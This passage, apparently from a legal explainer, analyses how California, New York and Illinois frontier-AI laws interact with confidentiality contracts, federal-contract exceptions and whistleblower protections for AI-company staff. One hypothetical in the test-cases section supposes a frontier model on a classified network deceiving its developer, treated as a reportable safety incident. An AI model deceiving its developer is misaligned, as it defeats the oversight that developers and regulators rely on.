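The chemical plant contract would survive under this test because the manufacturer mainly wanted a model to help run its plant. A separate agreement to pay the developer for not reporting incidents to the state probably would not survive, and the developer could not sue for its fee.

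### Contracts older than the law

A developer that signed a confidentiality agreement before the law existed has an additional defense in section 264 of the Restatement. Reed Smith's *Governmental regulations or orders* (2020) explains that this section can excuse a party when a new regulation or order makes performance impracticable and the parties had little or no reason to expect the change. The defense would easily cover an agreement from 2022, but it would be harder to apply to one from August 2025, when SB 53 was already before the Legislature.

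Section 264 can also excuse obligations other than silence, such as a promise to deliver a model by a certain date. It would not excuse a developer that missed the date because it forgot to file New York's disclosure statement. The delay would be the developer's own fault, since it could have obeyed the law and delivered on time.

A court might strike down a statute after a developer has reported an incident under it. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller's late delivery or non-delivery if it results from good-faith compliance with a regulation, even if the regulation "later proves to be invalid" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Business Disruption and Commercial Contracts (Part 3)*). A confidentiality agreement is not a sale of goods, but a court might apply the same reasoning to it.

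The partner can make its own constitutional argument under the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids a state to pass any "Law impairing the Obligation of Contracts". The clause restricts only the states, so a partner cannot use it against an act of Congress or the EU AI Act. A confidentiality agreement from 2024 predates all three frontier AI statutes, but one from May 2026 predates only Illinois's, since Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

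The U.S. Supreme Court stated the current test in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018). Mark Sveen bought life insurance in 1998 and named his wife, Kaye Melin, as the beneficiary. In 2002 Minnesota passed a law that automatically removes a spouse as beneficiary when the couple divorces. Sveen and Melin divorced in 2007, and Sveen died in 2011 without changing the policy. Melin argued that the state could not apply the law to a policy bought before it passed.

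Under the test, a court first asks whether the state law substantially impairs the contract. The court considers how far the law undermines the bargain, interferes with a party's reasonable expectations, and prevents that party from protecting or restoring its rights. If the impairment is substantial, the court asks whether the law is an "appropriate" and "reasonable" way to advance "a significant and legitimate public purpose".

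Melin lost at the first stage. The Court gave three reasons: most people don't want a former spouse to receive their insurance money, divorce courts could already change who received it, and Sveen could have restored Melin as beneficiary by sending in a form.

These reasons do not help California much. A reporting duty goes against what the partner wanted, and the partner cannot restore the secrecy by filing a form. But the Court also mentioned that it had upheld many laws requiring notices and filings. The parallel is imperfect because some of those laws only made people file papers to preserve their own rights, while SB 53 can require a developer to reveal information that a partner wants to keep secret. Still, a short confidential report to a state agency interferes little with a contract about running a chemical plant, though it interferes more with an agreement whose only subject is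 confidentiality.

Even if a court found a substantial impairment, the state would probably win at the second stage. Preventing mass deaths is a significant public purpose, and the incident reports are brief. Reason Foundation's *The U.S. Supreme Court and the Contract Clause Today* calls the test "somewhat mushy" and says it often favors state governments. Judges defer less to the state when it is a party to the contract, so they might look more closely at a developer's agreement with one of California's public universities.

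The Court in *Sveen* did not decide whether its test matches the original meaning of the Contracts Clause, and a later decision could protect old contracts more strongly. Even then, a partner's victory would be narrow, because SB 53's severability clause keeps the Act's other applications in force if a court finds one invalid.

### Choosing another jurisdiction's law

A contract may include a clause making the law of Texas, England or Singapore its governing law. A court then uses that law to interpret the contract and decide what one party owes the other. The clause does not bind California's Attorney General, who is not a party to the contract and can still enforce SB 53. It can therefore affect the partner's claim for damages, but not the developer's duty to report.

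Even on damages, a choice-of-law clause seldom makes a difference. Many American courts follow section 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992). They normally respect the parties' choice, but refuse if the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have applied without the clause. If the developer and the chemical plant were both in California and the contract chose Texas law, a California court would have good grounds to refuse. Texas courts also decline to enforce agreements that violate public policy, so choosing Texas law might not help the manufacturer anyway.

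A developer faces greater danger from a contract that also moves the dispute to a distant court or arbitrator with little interest in California's policies. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), employers cannot require employees who live and work in California to use out-of-state courts for claims that arise in California. Companies that contract with each other have no comparable protection.

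In the EU, the Rome I Regulation determines which country's law governs a contract. Article 9 makes an exception for "overriding mandatory provisions", rules that a country considers so crucial to its public interests that they apply whatever law governs the contract. Under Article 9(2), a court may apply the overriding rules of its own country. The EU AI Act is part of the law in every member state, so a German court could apply the Act's duty to supply information to the AI Office in a dispute over a contract governed by California law. The court would probably treat that duty as overriding.

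Under Article 9(3), a court may give effect to another country's overriding rules if a party has to perform the contract in that country and the rules make that performance unlawful. A developer sued in Germany for reporting an incident to California might rely on this provision, but it would have to show that it was supposed to keep its promise of silence in the United States. This is difficult to show because the promise applies everywhere at once. The developer could also cite *Greece v. Nikiforidis* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to take into account, as facts, foreign rules that Article 9(3) does not cover. A German judge could therefore consider a likely penalty in California as one of the facts of the case.

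The AI Office may demand a document that a contract under New York law forbids the developer to hand over. In an American court, section 264 of the Restatement favors the developer because it covers "domestic or foreign" regulations and orders. But an older treatise, Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, reports that some courts would not excuse a party because of a change in foreign law if the contract was made elsewhere and the foreign law did not govern it. Section 264 also applies only where a party is "having to comply", so it would not excuse a developer who handed over the document in response to a request it was free to decline.

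### Internal policies

A developer cannot use its own policy as a defense, because no other party has a right to insist on it. Suppose a policy forbids any incident report to leave the company without the general counsel's signature, and the general counsel is on a plane for most of the 24-hour reporting period. If the developer misses the deadline, it has broken the law. The policy may also count against the developer, as evidence that it knew the deadline and adopted a procedure that could not meet it.

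The same is true of published documents, because SB 53 does not list compliance with a company rule as a ground for redaction. A developer whose policy classifies all test results as confidential still has to summarize them in its transparency report.

A policy can become part of a contract, for instance when a developer promises a customer that it will follow its own confidentiality policy. The customer can then enforce the policy like any other contract term. This gives the developer no better excuse for failing to report, since a company cannot escape a public duty by promising a customer that it will follow its own rules.

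## Statutory clauses that override contracts or yield to them

A legislature can spare courts much of this analysis by stating in the statute what happens to an inconsistent contract. None of the three state AI laws has a clause that overrides commercial contracts in general, but SB 53 has one that makes the Act yield to certain contracts with the federal government.

### Five kinds of clause

A **bar** makes it unlawful to agree to a term or to enforce it. Under California's SB 53, for example, a developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting dangers. If the statute barred only "entering into" such a contract, a developer could still enforce one it had signed before the bar took effect. A bar does not specify what happens to the forbidden term, so a court still has to apply general contract law, under which it would very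 probably refuse to enforce the term.

A **voiding clause** cancels a conflicting contract term directly. The U.S. Code's *Federal contracts* (1978), section 2613 of title 16, covers contracts under which a federal agency sells electricity to a utility for resale. It bars any provision that would prevent the implementation of two parts of a federal law on utilities, and it makes any such provision "null and void". It applies only to contracts signed or renewed after November 9, 1978, so older contracts kept their terms until renewal.

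A **no-waiver rule** stops people from signing away their statutory rights. Section 22948.33 of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), part of a chapter on connected devices, makes "any waiver of the provisions of this chapter" void and unenforceable. A rule like this would help less with incident reporting, because SB 53 gives a customer that demands silence no rights to waive. The developer could argue that the two companies were trying to waive the Act itself, but a voiding clause would make that argument unnecessary.

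A **"notwithstanding" clause** ranks the statute above an agreement for a particular purpose. Under section 1194 of California's Labor Code, an employee can sue for the unpaid part of the minimum wage "notwithstanding any agreement to work for a lesser wage". The rest of the employment contract stays in force. The words after "notwithstanding" are worth checking because they often refer to another law instead of an agreement. The California Civil Code's *Section 3104* (2018) begins "Notwithstanding Section 3268 or any other law", which settles a possible conflict between statutes. The sentence affects agreements only because the rest of it is a no-waiver rule.

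Finally, a **yielding clause** makes the statute give way to the contract. Some of these clauses depend on the date of the contract. For example, one section of the Washington law on private detention facilities considered in *The GEO Group Inc v. Inslee* does not apply to a facility operating under a contract that was in effect before January 1, 2023. SB 53's yielding clause depends instead on who the parties are.

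The electricity law overrides conflicting federal contracts, while SB 53 yields to them. This is probably because Congress can tell federal agencies what they may agree to, and California cannot.

### The bans on shifting liability

Legislators in California and New York both considered voiding some contract terms in their AI laws, but these terms concerned liability, not secrecy. California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have voided any contract term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" arising from a violation. It would also have voided any term that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the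 model, and up to 30% for later violations.

Under the bill, a developer that had spent $200 million on computing power and faced a $20 million penalty could not have required its business customers to pay part of the penalty as a condition of using the model. It could probably still have bought insurance, because an insurer takes on the risk in exchange for a premium rather than access to the model. The bill would also have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit liability and if that structure would frustrate recovery.

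This clause would not have voided an ordinary confidentiality agreement, because a promise to keep quiet about an incident does not excuse the developer from a penalty or pass the penalty to anyone else. The clause was plainly aimed at indemnities and waivers, though a lawyer could argue that secrecy "burdens" enforcement by hiding the evidence.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an early version of the RAISE Act numbered A. 6453-A, copied both the voiding clause and the rule on corporate structure almost word for word. The next version, A. 6453-B, contains neither. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces this later text, which the Legislature passed and Governor Hochul signed on December 19, 2025. The Legislature therefore dropped the ban on shifting liability before the vote, and the 2026 rewrite did not restore it, so **the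 final RAISE Act kept none of these terms**.

Legislators instead added a sentence that helps developers. Section 1427 of the final law, as published by the New York State Senate, preserves a large developer's ability to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from an incident. A developer could use this to argue that the chemical manufacturer caused an accident by disabling a safety valve. The sentence does not transfer the developer's reporting duty to the manufacturer or guarantee that a court would enforce a contract requiring the manufacturer to pay the developer's fines.

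Some published advice still describes the deleted clause as law. *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) tells companies that contractual attempts to shift liability are void and that regulators can look behind their corporate structure. The article combines the final law's penalties of $1 million and $3 million with provisions from A. 6453-A. A developer that followed this advice might give up an indemnity clause that the RAISE Act does not forbid.

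General law still limits these clauses. Under section 2773 of California's Civil Code, an agreement to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows the act is unlawful when doing it. A developer that deliberately hides an incident therefore could not make its customer pay the resulting SB 53 penalty, though one that missed the reporting deadline through an honest mistake would have a better claim.

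A partner might argue from the deletion that New York considered overriding contracts and decided against it. It could add that the state's legislators know how to void a contract term when they want to. The day she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul also signed BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 5405* (2025), which voids terms in construction contracts that let a customer withhold more than a set amount of the payment. This argument is weak for confidentiality agreements. The deleted clause was about who pays for a violation, so its removal is little evidence of whether legislators wanted to let companies agree not to report one.

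### The federal-contract exception

Under section 5(d) of SB 53, the Act "shall not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms" of contracts "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer".

The Act does not define "strictly conflicts", but the phrase does not naturally cover a contract that merely makes compliance slower or more expensive. The words "to the extent" limit the exception further. If a contract forbids the developer from discussing one military project, the developer must still publish its frontier AI framework and report incidents outside that project.

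The exception is otherwise broad. It applies to the whole Act, including the employee protections. Unlike the Washington law, it has no cut-off date, so a contract signed next year can displace duties that already exist. It also covers any federal entity and any subject, not just defense or classified work.

SB 1047 contained a narrower version that set aside only the section on safety measures, audits and incident reports. It also stated that this section still applied to any use outside the federal contract, even if a federal entity had already used the model. SB 53 omits both limits.

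The second omission could matter a great deal if a developer builds a model for the Navy under a contract that forbids it to reveal any risk assessment of that model, and then sells the same model to hospitals. SB 1047 would have required the developer to meet the bill's duties for the hospital sales. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that the Navy contract still prevents it from publishing a summary of the assessments. The Attorney General could answer that the contract does not require the developer to sell to hospitals, so the developer created any conflict itself. The word "strictly" and the instruction to construe the Act liberally both favor the Attorney General, but the missing language gives the developer a serious argument.

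### Four test cases

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a frontier model on a classified network. Its contract forbids the developer to reveal anything about the deployment to anyone without a security clearance. The model then deceives the developer in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident.

The exception would probably excuse the developer from filing the 15-day report with California's Office of Emergency Services, unless the federal agency approves an unclassified version. It would not necessarily excuse the developer from the 24-hour disclosure of an imminent danger. That disclosure can go to any appropriate authority, including a law enforcement agency, so the developer may be able to tell cleared federal investigators and comply with both SB 53 and the contract. Publication duties would seldom conflict with the contract either, because SB 53 allows redactions for national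 security. If the federal agency had received the model mainly to evaluate it, the developer would not owe a transparency report, because SB 53 does not count this as deployment.

Suppose a defense company has a contract with the Army and hires the developer to supply a model. The Army requires the company to impose the same secrecy terms on its suppliers, and it does. But the developer's subcontract is with the defense company, which is not a federal government entity, so the exception does not apply on its face. The developer could solve this by signing a separate confidentiality agreement with the Army.

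The same problem can arise on the developer's side. SB 53 counts affiliates only when measuring revenue, so if a sales subsidiary that trained no model signs the federal contract in its own name, the state could argue that the contract is not with a frontier developer.

A developer might ask a federal agency for a contract clause that forbids the developer to disclose test results, and an agency with no preference might agree. The exception's wording favors the developer because it depends on the contract's terms, not on who proposed them. A court would have good reason to resist this result, because otherwise a developer could escape the Act by asking a friendly agency to require secrecy. The court might hold that the clause was a sham, or that there is no strict conflict if the agency would have consented to disclosure. The outcome would probably depend on evidence of whether the agency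 had its own interest in secrecy.

Many confidentiality terms that developers request do not raise this problem, because they bind the agency. An agency's promise to protect the developer's trade secrets does not stop the developer from making a report.

**An unsigned understanding.** An official and a company executive agree by phone that neither will discuss a model's failures. Their agreement would very probably not qualify for the exception, which requires a contract. Only officials with actual authority can bind the federal government to a contract. Courts sometimes find an unsigned federal contract in the parties' conduct, but they still require authority and an intention to be bound. Even a signed memorandum is not a contract if the parties agreed that it would create no legal obligations.

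| Situation | Does the Act yield? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Classified deployment | Probably, for the 15-day report | Whether the agency allows an unclassified report |
| Subcontract | Probably not | No contract between the developer and a federal entity |
| Term the developer requested | Uncertain | Whether the agency had its own reason for secrecy |
| Unsigned understanding | Very probably not | No authority or intention to make a contract |

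### Who decides whether the exception applies

SB 53 does not require any agency to approve a developer's use of the exception, and the developer does not have to disclose that it is relying on it. The developer therefore first decides for itself whether to file a report. If the Attorney General learns of the incident and disagrees, the state can sue for a penalty, and a court decides whether the exception applies. Courts usually expect the party claiming an exception to prove that it applies. That could be difficult for a developer whose contract is classified, and the federal government might intervene to keep the contract out of court.

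*The GEO Group Inc v. Inslee* shows how a court can handle such a clause. GEO, a private prison company, ran a detention center in Tacoma for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The court looked at when the parties had last modified their contract (January 2021) and when it would end (September 2025), and concluded that the relevant section of Washington's law did not currently apply. It also found that GEO had not shown that ICE would extend the contract, or on what terms. A court that took the same approach to SB 53 would want to see the actual contract clause that conflicts with the Act, so a developer could not rely on a federal contract it only hoped to sign.

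A developer that is unsure can reduce its risk by asking the agency in writing whether the contract allows a limited report. If the agency says no, the developer has evidence of a strict conflict.

### What the exception implies about other contracts

If a court infers from this exception that SB 53 yields to no other contracts, the inference will cover contracts with private companies and also those with public bodies outside the federal government, such as the University of California, the city of Los Angeles or the British government.

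Private contracts sometimes prevail. The exception determines whether the developer has a duty under the Act but leaves open whether a partner can recover damages, and private contracts can still forbid optional disclosures.

### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's nor Illinois's law contains a federal-contract exception. The Illinois General Assembly copied much of SB 53 but left this clause out.

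| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, A. 6453-A | RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voids terms that shift liability | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yields to federal contracts | Yes, one section | Yes, whole Act | No | No | No |
| States that it yields to preemption by federal law | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preserves the argument that others caused the harm | No | No | No | Yes | No |

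The last two rows matter less than they may appear to. Valid federal law overrides state law even if the state law has no clause to that effect, and a developer normally doesn't need a statute's permission to argue that someone else caused an accident.

A federal contractor in New York or Illinois would have to rely on the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which prevents states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, struck down a California law on the cleanup of a contaminated site. The law required the land to be made fit for subsistence farming, a stricter standard than the Department of Energy's plan. The court held that the law regulated the department's cleanup directly and discriminated against Boeing as a federal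 contractor. In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the court ruled against California's ban on private detention facilities because the ban would have overridden ICE's decision to use contractors.

These cases do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, and they would be hard to apply to the frontier AI statutes because those statutes cover every frontier developer and do not single out federal contractors. The same distinction appears in *GEO Group v. Ryan* (2026), where GEO challenged a new Colorado law that applied only to immigration detention facilities but did not dispute that the state's longstanding general health and safety rules applied to its facility.

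A developer with classified information would still have a strong defense in all three states, because federal secrecy law would override a state duty to reveal it. The states differ on ordinary contracts. Suppose a developer supplies a model that helps the Social Security Administration draft letters, under a contract that forbids the developer to disclose any malfunction. If a malfunction is a critical safety incident, SB 53 would yield to the contract, but the New York and Illinois laws probably would not, so the developer would have to break the contract and report to both states within 72 hours. California's exception may therefore provide little relief to a company that operates nationally.

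### Whether to adopt a general override clause

A legislature could add a clause to these laws voiding any contract term that blocks a required disclosure. The main argument for such a clause is certainty. The developer in the chemical plant example would probably win under general contract law, but its lawyers would have to reach that conclusion while a 24-hour deadline was running. A clear clause would let them answer almost immediately, and would make an arbitrator less likely to rule incorrectly.

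The voiding clause would be a weak deterrent on its own, although supporters can also argue that it would discourage companies from writing silencing terms. A company loses nothing if a court strikes out a void term, and if nobody challenges it, the term can still silence a person who believes it is binding, as the former Astra employee did. A legislature that wanted to deter these terms would need to prohibit them and penalize companies that use them.

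The most serious objection to a broad clause is that it could void more of a contract than the term that conflicts with the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Military Installation and Critical Infrastructure Protection Act* (2025), a bill to restrict foreign ownership of land, "voids any current contract in conflict with this Act", according to its official synopsis. In an AI law, those words could cancel the manufacturer's entire contract because of one ten-day silence clause, leaving the manufacturer without the model that helps run its plant. They would also invite a challenge under the Contracts Clause because they apply to existing agreements.

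A broad override clause could harm third parties. For example, a hospital might share patient records with a developer under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the legislature voided every confidentiality agreement "inconsistent with" an AI transparency law, the developer might claim it was free to discuss the records, even though no law required it to disclose them. Patients would lose protection without the public learning anything about the model's safety.

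Opponents can also argue that the clause is redundant, because California's Civil Code already prevents private parties from contracting out of a law established for a public reason. Adding the clause to one statute might weaken others, because a contract partner could argue that the legislature did not intend laws without the clause to override contracts.

The argument that an override clause is redundant is strongest for an urgent call to the police and weakest for publication and audits, where a partner has a better claim to secrecy and general law is less predictable. On balance, a narrow clause seems worth having. The objections about destroyed contracts and innocent third parties are objections to careless drafting, and if legislators fear that the clause will imply gaps in existing law, they can add that it does not limit that law. A 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature would prohibit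 and void secrecy agreements between public bodies and prospective data centers, but limit the effect on contracts by requiring courts to separate the void provisions from the rest.

### A model clause

A legislature could use the following wording:

> A contract term, whenever agreed, is void to the extent that it prohibits, delays or penalizes a disclosure that this Act requires, to a recipient that this Act designates. The rest of the contract remains in force. This section does not limit any other law.

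| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| "A contract term" | Limits the clause to individual terms. It does not mention internal policies, because they give nobody a right to enforce. |
| "whenever agreed" | Covers contracts older than the Act. A cautious legislature could follow the electricity law and write "agreed or renewed after" a certain date. |
| "is void" | Prevents a partner from obtaining damages or a court order. It does not make signing the contract an offense. |
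| "to the extent that" | Keeps the term alive for other purposes, so the manufacturer can still stop the developer from briefing the press. |
| "prohibits" | Covers a complete ban on disclosure, including one that depends on a partner's consent. |
| "delays" | Covers the ten-day silence clause, but only where it runs past a legal deadline. |
| "penalizes" | Covers a fixed sum payable for reporting, and probably a right to terminate the contract because of a report. |
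| "a disclosure that this Act requires" | Excludes voluntary disclosures and details beyond the legal minimum. |
| "to a recipient that this Act designates" | Covers the public, an agency or an auditor, depending on the duty. It prevents a developer from using a duty to inform an agency as an excuse to inform a newspaper. |
| "The rest of the contract remains in force" | Stops either side from using one void term to escape the whole bargain. |
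| "does not limit any other law" | Preserves the general rules on public policy and answers the argument that the clause implies gaps elsewhere. |

"Penalizes" is the least certain word in the clause. A partner with a general right to leave on 30 days' notice could give notice the day after a report and deny that the report was the reason. Replacing the word with "imposes a payment for" would remove the doubt but allow partners to terminate the contract in retaliation. To prevent retaliation, a legislature would do better to ban it expressly and state who has to prove the partner's motive.

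In SB 53, the model clause would not affect federal contracts, because under section 5(d) the whole Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with one. In New York or Illinois, the clause would purport to void terms in federal contracts too. Those states could avoid a constitutional dispute by excluding contracts with federal entities from the clause. The duty to report would remain, and a court could decide whether federal law overrides it.

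## Employee confidentiality rules and the right to report

SB 53 leaves most commercial contracts to general law, but it restricts a developer's contracts with some of its staff. Suppose the safety committee in the chemical plant example blames the missing log entries on a software fault, and the developer tells no authority about the plant. An engineer who traced the deletions thinks the committee is wrong. Her employment contract forbids her to discuss the company's work with outsiders, and company policy requires the legal department's approval before she contacts any government agency.

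A California law lets an AI developer's employee in the state report to the Attorney General even if confidentiality rules forbid it, and bars the developer from punishing her for doing so. The law does not protect her if she gives the same information to a newspaper.

### Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code

SB 53 added section 1107.1 (full text on FindLaw), which bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing, or entering into any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making certain disclosures. The developer also may not retaliate against an employee who makes one.

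The developer in the example breaks the law by adopting its policy on government agencies, even if it never disciplines anyone under that policy. The ban applies to both employment contracts and staff handbooks, so a developer can't avoid it by moving a restriction from the contract to the handbook.

The Labor Code defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Coverage depends on the person's duties, not their job title. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is covered, and a recruiter is not. It is unclear whether the definition covers a programmer who discovers a problem outside their own duties. It leaves out independent contractors and the staff of outside evaluators, and it does not mention former employees.

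For this purpose, the definition of a critical safety incident is slightly broader than the one for incidents a company must report to the state. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that it includes theft of model weights that damages only property. A security engineer who guards against such theft can therefore be a covered employee.

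The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities that puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger", or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. The belief can turn out to be wrong, and the dangerous activity does not have to be illegal. But the usual high threshold for catastrophic risk still applies. This part of the section does not cover an employee's fear that a chatbot will encourage individual users to harm themselves, though that concern is serious.

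The engineer in the example can probably rely on both grounds. People in a nearby town are in danger, and once 24 hours have passed without a call to any authority, the developer has broken SB 53's rule on urgent disclosure.

Under the section, an employee may give the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

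| The engineer tells | Does section 1107.1(a) protect her? |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General or the FBI | Yes |
| Her manager | Yes |
| A colleague with no power to investigate | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not listed, but another law protects her if she reports a violation |
| An outside evaluator working for the developer | No |
| A journalist | No |

The absence of the Office of Emergency Services is odd because the office must accept incident reports from any member of the public, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An employee who reports to the office would be wise to send the same report to the Attorney General.

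According to the digest, reports under the whistleblower provisions are exempt from California's public records law. An employee can therefore include a business partner's secrets in a report to the state without making them available through public records requests.

Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, for example through a workplace notice or an annual written notice that each employee acknowledges. A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

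### Proving retaliation

Developers rarely admit that they fired someone for reporting a danger, so the result of a lawsuit often depends on who has to prove what. Under section 1107.1, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that protected reporting was a contributing factor in the dismissal. Reporting doesn't have to be the only reason, or even the main one.

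If the employee succeeds, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California courts understand this standard to require a high probability. A jury that thought it 60% likely that the developer would have fired the employee anyway should therefore find for the employee.

Tofigh Law reproduces the same test for California's general whistleblower law. The California Supreme Court applied it in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint, said a supervisor had told him to mix unpopular colors wrongly so the company would not have to buy them back. He complained, and the company later fired him, citing poor performance. The court held that he did not have to prove this explanation was a pretext. The same should be true under section 1107.1, which has almost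 identical wording. An employer with a real reason for a dismissal can still lose if it cannot show that this reason would have been enough without the report.

An employee can also ask for a temporary court order, such as one restoring the job, before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The section sets no fixed fine, but a court can make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

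### Other laws that protect reports

Section 1107.1 adds to several older laws, which cover more people but often fewer subjects.

| Law | Who can use it | Subject | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Catastrophic danger, or an SB 53 violation | Attorney General, federal authority, certain people in the company |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Violation of law | Government agency, certain people in the company |
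| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual | Suspected violation of law | Government official or attorney, in confidence; sealed court filing |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible securities violation | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others | Breach of listed EU laws | Company channel or authority; the public in limited cases |
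| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violation, or substantial and specific danger | Supervisor or public body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violation, or substantial and specific danger | Government agency, certain people in the company |

Section 1102.5 applies to almost every employer in California. The California Department of Industrial Relations explains that this includes the University of California and other public bodies. The section protects employees who report a violation of SB 53 even if they are not covered employees. Its text, as given in Shouse Law's *Labor Code 1102.5*, forbids employers to adopt a "rule, regulation, or policy" against protected reports but does not mention contracts. Section 1107.1(b) partly fills this gap by forbidding frontier developers to sign contracts that stop covered employees from making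 reports that section 1102.5 protects.

**Trade secrets.** An employee who reports a danger may have to reveal a trade secret to explain it. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also applies to documents filed in court under seal. It covers contractors, so an outside evaluator's staff could use it too.

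The immunity in section 1833(b) does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract, and it applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. If the engineer told the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that broke no law, section 1107.1 would protect her but section 1833(b) would not. A trade secret lawsuit against her would probably still count as retaliation. She would be safer if she could identify a law that she reasonably thought the developer had broken.

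Employers must describe the immunity, or cite a policy that does, in any contract that governs an employee's or contractor's use of confidential information. An employer that leaves this out can still sue the employee or contractor over a stolen trade secret, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal trade secrets statute.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of no case in which the form had silenced anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. It would protect an employee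 who told the SEC that a developer had misled investors about its safety testing, but not one who reported a purely technical danger.

Article 24 of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. This covers agreements to arbitrate future disputes, which California's section 1107.1 does not mention. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends the Directive to reports of violations of the Act. Unlike California's law, the Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

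The final RAISE Act has no counterpart to section 1107.1, so an employee in New York would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Section 740 covers "substantial and specific" dangers without requiring a catastrophic risk, and it expressly protects former employees. But an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger. Section 740 forbids retaliation but does not expressly ban restrictive contracts.

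Illinois's general Whistleblower Act also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, and it bans policies that stop employees from telling a government agency about suspected violations. It protects some disclosures to a supervisor at an organization that contracts with the employer. An employee might use that provision to defend a conversation with an outside evaluator, although it wasn't designed for AI evaluators.

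Congress is considering a national rule, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

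### How many documents an employee may take

A right to report a danger does not include a right to copy everything that might be relevant to it. The leading example is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso worked for a defense contractor and suspected it of defrauding the government. When she learned that the company was eliminating her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, or tens of thousands of pages. They included trade secrets, confidential communications with lawyers and sensitive government information. She then sued the company on the government's behalf, and the company sued her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

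Cafasso argued that public policy should excuse a whistleblower from such an agreement. The court ruled for the company on the contract claim. It did not decide whether an exception exists, but said that anyone relying on one would have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue their whistleblower claim. Cafasso could not show this for such a large and indiscriminate collection.

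The engineer in the chemical plant example would be in a much better position if she gave the Attorney General only the deleted log entries, the override records and the committee's decision. If she copied the whole monitoring database, including records of hospitals and banks unrelated to the plant, her position would resemble Cafasso's. She could avoid most of this risk by describing the remaining files and telling investigators where to find them, since the Attorney General can subpoena them.

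*Cafasso* concerned fraud against the government and predates both section 1833(b) and section 1107.1, so a court might now be more lenient toward an employee. But section 1107.1 protects "disclosing" information and does not address how the employee obtained it, and section 1833(b) expressly does not excuse unlawful access to material. The EU Directive gives more protection, since a whistleblower is not liable for acquiring information unless the acquisition was a crime in its own right.

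### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

The best-known dispute over an AI developer's employment contracts predates the frontier AI statutes. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to either sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

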